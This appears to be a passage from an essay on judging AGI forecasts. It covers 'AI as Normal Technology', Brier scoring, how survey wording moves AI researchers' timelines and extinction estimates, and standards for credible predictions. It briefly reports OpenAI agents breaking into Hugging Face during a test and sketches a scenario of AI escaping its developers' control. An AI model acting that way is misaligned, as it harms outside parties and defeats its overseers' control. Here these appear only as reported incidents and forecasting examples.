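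An industry can also exaggerate without anyone lying. Suppose AGI is twenty years away, and ten founders honestly estimate when it will arrive, with guesses ranging from five years to thirty-five. If investors fund the founder who says five, the best-known company will have a leader who is sincere but badly wrong. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from a sales campaign.

### AI as a normal technology

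In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an influential sceptical argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. *AI as Normal Technology*, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they call normal even though both changed the world. They reject the idea, shared by utopians and doomsayers, that AI is like a separate species. They accept that AI will keep improving, but expect its transformative effects to take decades.

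Their reason is that an invention must go through several stages before it changes society. Narayanan gives an example of each in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers develop a method, such as large language models. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early users then try it, perhaps by making simple apps. Finally, people and organisations adapt to what it makes possible.

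Each of the four stages can be slow for its own reasons. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) points out that nearly a year after the first release of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, hardly anyone was using them until GPT-5 began to switch to them automatically. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. If the four stages take 2, 3, 5 and 10 years, halving the first shortens the whole process only from 20 years to 19.

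Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. They don't think it would lead to superintelligence, because an AI system can't remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. They also think people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so doesn't seem particularly hard.

They admit that many readers find their thesis almost tautological, and say that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it, because it concerns AI's effects and not its capabilities. That makes it hard to test with benchmarks. It is also hard to check today because it is about the coming decades, which is the same complaint Belsunces Gonçalves makes about promises of AGI.

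They have made some testable predictions. They expect the world in 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025". They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Their prediction about forecasting rests on what they call irreducible error. The Brier score measures a forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the available information gives a candidate a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21 over many such elections, while a forecaster who says 60% will average 0.22. A far more intelligent machine could therefore score only slightly better than a good human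 team.

Alexander replied that there is no evolutionary reason for people to be the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability comes from tools, including AI, and training, and isn't fixed by biology. Their answer is fair, but it makes the prediction harder to disprove, because people who borrow an AI system's forecast will do about as well as the system. A useful test would need rules, set in advance, about which tools the human team may use.

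Evidence from the past year counts against the persuasion prediction. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI out-persuaded elite debaters, though the speed and length of its responses seem to have helped. It also found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Donating costs people money, but they may be glad to do it, so this isn't quite persuasion against self-interest.

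The July break-in more directly challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that connecting an agent to the internet is already a kind of deployment, and that ordinary security would have stopped the attack. Even so, a leading company failed at a kind of control they had described as not particularly hard.

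METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's own research also challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. An AI company can use its own models without waiting for schools, courts or airports to adapt, so slow adoption elsewhere may not slow AI research much. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, a view that looks less secure now. Their argument about the wider economy has held up better, since they would expect a gap like the one between programmers' extra activity and their software releases.

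Some critics object to the word "normal". One asks in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* how the word can describe a future that Narayanan himself foresees, in which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. Another critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Like the argument that AGI talk is a sales story, this fails because an idea can be correct even when people have a motive to believe or promote it.

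Watters (2026) objects from the opposite side in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. In a November talk for a series critical of AI in education, she noted how different the word "normal" is from the "snake oil" of the pair's previous book. A theory that likens AI to electricity is of little use to teachers who want to keep AI out of their classrooms.

The essay nevertheless remains a central reference in the debate. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) made "Is artificial intelligence normal?" the fundamental question. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that writers on AGI treat it as a kind of alchemy that will dissolve human institutions, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect those institutions to slow it down. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) says people are taking up generative AI in "the most normal way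 imaginable".

Narayanan and Kapoor have also worked with the *AI 2027* team on a statement of what they agree about. The pair want to turn their project for testing AI agents into an early warning system that would show when agents become capable enough to transform real work in a particular field. Their plainest prediction is for 2027, the year their book is due, but they haven't said how different from 2025 the world would have to look for them to be wrong.

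## What separates a credible forecast from a persuasive story?

Narayanan and Kapoor could make their prediction for 2027 checkable by choosing a few figures now, such as the unemployment rate, and giving the probability that each will stay within a stated range. Company leaders and people who warn of extinction could do the same with their own claims. Meeting the standards below lets other people find out how good a forecast is, though it doesn't make the forecast right.

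### Seven standards

A forecast needs a defined event, a date and a probability, because a claim that lacks one of them can be defended after almost any outcome. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". One reader may take "meaningful" to mean 1% and another 30%, and "very near term" could mean one year or five. Christiano may well be right to worry, but if nothing has gone wrong by 2030, nobody will be able to tell how good his forecast was.

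The forecaster should write the resolution criteria beforehand and let someone else apply them. Otherwise, even a forecaster acting in good faith may be tempted to pick the most flattering interpretation when the deadline comes. OpenAI itself defined its automated research intern, measured it and announced success.

A base rate is how often similar events have happened before. Starting from a base rate keeps the details of a single case from dominating the estimate, though the forecaster has to decide which events are similar. Enthusiasts' deadlines for human-level AI have a poor record, which is a reason to give the next one a low starting probability, but sceptics' claims that language models would never manage some particular task also have a poor record, which is a reason to raise it. A forecaster who mentions only one of these records biases the estimate.

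An explicit model lets other people change an assumption and see how much the forecast changes, as titotal did with *AI 2027*. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, used one to estimate a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but warned that a single average can mislead when the inputs are very uncertain. Suppose one forecaster is sure that the risk is 10%, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 20% or almost zero, depending on whether AI systems develop goals of their own. Both would report 10%, but only a model would show that learning whether AI systems develop such goals could double the second forecaster's estimate or reduce it to almost zero.

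A published record of forecasts has to include the misses, or it shows only the lucky hits. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that AGI forecasting has too few resolved forecasts to measure calibration and too little independent checking of its most influential models. They want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict.

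Disclosing interests helps listeners allow for a motive they might otherwise miss. In a series of video interviews with current and former employees of AI laboratories, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade Research, the nonprofit behind the series, also disclosed that it had approached people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were the most likely to agree. The alarm several of them expressed is therefore weak evidence about their colleagues' views.

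Forecasters should also state in advance what would change their minds, so that they can't explain away whatever happens. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI to be far off should reconsider if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own, or if more than half of AI research is substantially automated.

Even a trigger like this needs a definition of substantial automation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a scale of automation that runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it is fully autonomous. Anthropic estimates that more than 90% of its AI research and development is at AL3 ("AI collaborates") or above. Anthropic has passed the trigger if AL3 counts as substantial automation, but if only AL5 counts, the 90% figure doesn't show whether it has.

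### Scoring forecasts

The Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by a certain date and another gives it 40%. If it doesn't arrive, the first scores 0.9², or 0.81, and the second scores 0.4², or 0.16. If it does, they score 0.01 and 0.36. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

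The doubtful forecaster's better score doesn't prove better judgement. If the evidence justified 90%, the confident forecaster would average the better score over many such events (0.09 against 0.34), but the doubtful one would still score better on one event in ten. A single result is more informative when the forecasts are far apart. The failure was six times as likely on the doubtful forecaster's view (60%) as on the confident one's (10%), which is fairly strong evidence for the doubtful view. If the forecasts had been 40% and 20%, the failure would have been only 1.3 times as likely under the lower forecast as under the higher one.

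Measuring calibration takes many more results. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to events that happen half the time is overconfident. But over ten independent events, there is a 17% chance that seven or more will happen and the forecaster will look well calibrated or even too cautious. Over a hundred, the chance that at least 70 will happen is below one in ten thousand.

Calibration alone isn't enough, because a forecaster can achieve it without knowing much. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and averages a Brier score of 0.21. A better forecaster might say 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it would rain on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. That forecaster is equally well calibrated but averages 0.09, where lower is better, and is more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

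AGI can first arrive only once, so nobody can build a track record by predicting it. Forecasters can build one by predicting benchmark scores, company revenues and employment, which have new results every few months. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel on such questions every month. A good record on these questions gives more reason to trust someone's next benchmark forecast than their date for AGI.

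### How wording moves the date

The research group AI Impacts has run four rounds of a survey of AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. AI Impacts asked one group when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and another when machines could do the same for every occupation. It told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

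An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast dates for these two milestones should therefore be close together, but they were 69 years apart. Every round of the survey has a gap like this, including the original, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the latest, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The first row below comes partly from the 2017 paper and the last from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

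| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do all tasks | 50% chance that machines can do all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Before the question about all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would take over last. Thinking about these jobs may have reminded them of obstacles they wouldn't think of when asked about "tasks". People may also have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

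The forecast also depends on how the question is asked. When the researchers gave people a probability and asked for a year, the combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 17 years, compared with 34 years when they gave people years and asked for probabilities. The published date of 2047 weights both groups equally. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the result also depends on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves.

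A journalist could therefore report from the same survey that AI researchers expect machines to surpass them in 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116. The change between rounds is more informative than any of these dates, because the wording of the questions stayed almost the same. Between 2016 and 2024, the date for all tasks moved 19 years closer and the date for all occupations moved 40 years closer. Researchers have become much more optimistic about the pace of AI, but they could still be wrong.

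Questions about extinction have the same weakness. In 2023, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Others estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way that AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so its figure should have been lower. Like the forecasters who considered an invasion of Poland, people gave a higher number when the question named a specific cause.

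How a question is asked can affect answers far more among people with less technical training. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates when they saw the odds of other rare events.

In the 2024 round, the median for the general question doubled to 10%, but the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, and about half of them now give 10% or more, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. Only about a tenth of the researchers invited replied, and those working at the leading companies are probably underrepresented. Katja Grace, who helps run the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate their methods,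 but even a well-run survey measures only what researchers believe.

### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think all three fail in this case.

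Insurers justify their forecasts with past cases, such as accidents among similar drivers. Unusual events are harder to forecast, but forecasters can often find something comparable. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so, but a forecaster could look at failed negotiations or at withdrawals from other international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor think nothing comparable exists for AI. The extinction of animal species, for example, is not evidence about whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

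A forecast can also be credible because it rests on a reliable theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often impacts large enough to threaten humanity occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

That leaves personal judgement, and judgements differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates too close to zero to be visible on the organisers' graph. Hinton, after endorsing Hubinger's estimate, added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

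A forecaster's record could justify trusting their judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that you can't tell from a record who exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably, using the Brier score, that this forecaster is worse.

The trillion figure assumes that the two forecast different events and that few of those events are rare. A test using only rare events would be much quicker. If someone correctly gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each, the probability that none of them happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. It would be harder to find 300 events similar enough to extinction by AI for the result to matter. Waiting doesn't help much either, because if humanity survives the next decade, the likelihood ratio favouring a forecast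 of 1% over one of 10% will be just 1.1.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it. They mention in a note that forecasters could also have reasons to guess too low, but leave those aside because the people calling for restrictions carry the burden of proof. Their underlying political concern is that a government that bans companies from releasing certain models should be able to explain why, and that an expert guess of 10% doesn't explain it well.

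The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability can express a degree of belief about an event that has never happened. This criticism mostly misses their point, because they accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events but object to basing public policy on these particular estimates.

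A reader's comment under the essay is more damaging. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, and the reader asks how they can be so confident about what would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. A government that decides against restrictions also relies on a judgement of how likely disaster is, even if officials never state it as a number.

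Disagreement among experts also matters less for some decisions than for others. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey put the risk at 1% or less, half put it at 10% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Suppose, though, that a government would pay for better safety testing if the risk were above 0.1%, and would halt AI development only if it were above 15%. Estimates of 1%, 10% and 25% all support the testing, while only 25% supports the halt. The estimates may therefore be reliable enough to justify cheap precautions but not drastic ones. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

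Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which over 100 experts contributed, calls this the "evidence dilemma". If a safeguard takes three years to introduce and convincing evidence appears one year before the danger, a government that waits for the evidence will have the safeguard in place two years after the danger arrives.

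In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, Irving (2026), who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. The prospect of learning the answers too late is a good reason not to demand proof before acting. But it doesn't support an estimate of 50% over one of 5%, and someone could use the same argument to justify precautions against almost any imagined catastrophe.

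Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments could prepare for an AI disaster without first agreeing on how likely one is, as military planners do for a war over Taiwan. They also want forecasters to say how the risk would change under different policies, because an official who knows only that the chance of disaster is 20% can't tell whether a particular law would reduce it.

Small incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, have accumulated since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. In time they might help forecasters estimate the risk of an AI disaster, as small impacts do for asteroids. But astronomers know how an asteroid's size relates to its energy, while nobody knows how the frequency of minor AI break-ins relates to the chance of a disaster. That relationship is especially hard to work out because companies improve their security after each break-in.

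### Five claims against the standards

The table applies the seven standards to five claims about AGI: Huang's announcement, OpenAI's goal for March 2028, *AI 2027* as published, Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction within a decade, and the sceptics' view that language models are a dead end.

| Standard | "AGI has arrived" | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | *AI 2027* | Extinction risk above 10% | Language models can't lead to AGI |
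|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event, date and probability | No | Date only | Yes, for the superhuman coder | Yes, as a minimum | No |
| Outside judge | No | No | No | No | No |
| Base rate | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Explicit model | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Published record | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Disclosed interests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Varies |
| What would change their mind | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |

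Huang's claim does well only on openness about interests, because everyone knows he sells AI chips. He could rewrite it with someone else's definition and judge: "There is an 80% chance that, by the end of 2027, most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel will agree that AGI exists." He would then risk being visibly wrong within about a year.

OpenAI set its goal for a specific month, which makes it more precise than the prediction in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI will automate most AI research "within a few years". The company also has a track record, though it consists of one earlier goal that the company graded itself. But OpenAI gives no probability, and "automated researcher" could describe several levels of automation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that OpenAI's research organisation already uses 5.7 workdays of effort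 by AI agents for every workday of human labour. That ratio measures effort, so it could rise to 50 while people still made every important decision.

A better version would give a 70% chance that, by 31 March 2028, an OpenAI system will complete at least half of a set of month-long research projects without human help. An outside group such as METR would choose the projects in secret and grade the results. OpenAI could add that it would lower the 70% if its systems had completed fewer than a tenth of the projects by mid-2027.

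*AI 2027* meets the most standards because of the forecasts published alongside the story. Its authors extrapolated a measured trend, which is a partial base rate, let critics rerun their model, and have since graded and revised their predictions. Its main weakness is that the story's date is much more prominent than the forecasts. It could have opened with Lifland's overall view at the time, a 50% chance of a superhuman coder by 2030, and named an outsider to decide when one exists. It could also have given a probability for each later step, assuming the earlier ones had happened, to show readers how quickly confidence in the full plot should fall.

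Hubinger's estimate has an event, a deadline and a minimum probability, which is more than most company leaders offer. But it has no published model, and if it came true, nobody would be alive to grade it. He could divide it into stages, such as a 50% chance that AI systems will be able to do all AI research by 2031, a 50% chance that they would then escape their developers' control, and a 40% chance that, if they escaped, they would kill everyone by 2036. These multiply to 10%.

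Writing out the stages would let other people score the forecast for 2031, and everyone would know in advance how the result should affect the rest. If AI systems reached that level, the estimate would double to 20%. If they didn't, extinction by 2036 through this route would look much less likely, and he would have to name another route or lower his estimate.

The long history of failed promises about AI gives the sceptics' claim some support, though sceptics have been wrong too, as LeCun was about objects on tables. But the claim has no deadline, and a sceptic who meant only that larger models won't be enough could credit almost any future success to the tools and training methods that companies have added.

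A sceptic could use Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks to make a testable forecast, such as a 10% chance that any system built around a language model, with whatever tools and training its developers choose, will manage eight of the ten by the end of 2030. Judges accepted by both sides would decide whether a system had succeeded. If an enthusiast gave the same event a 90% chance, one of the two would turn out to have given the actual outcome nine times the probability the other did.
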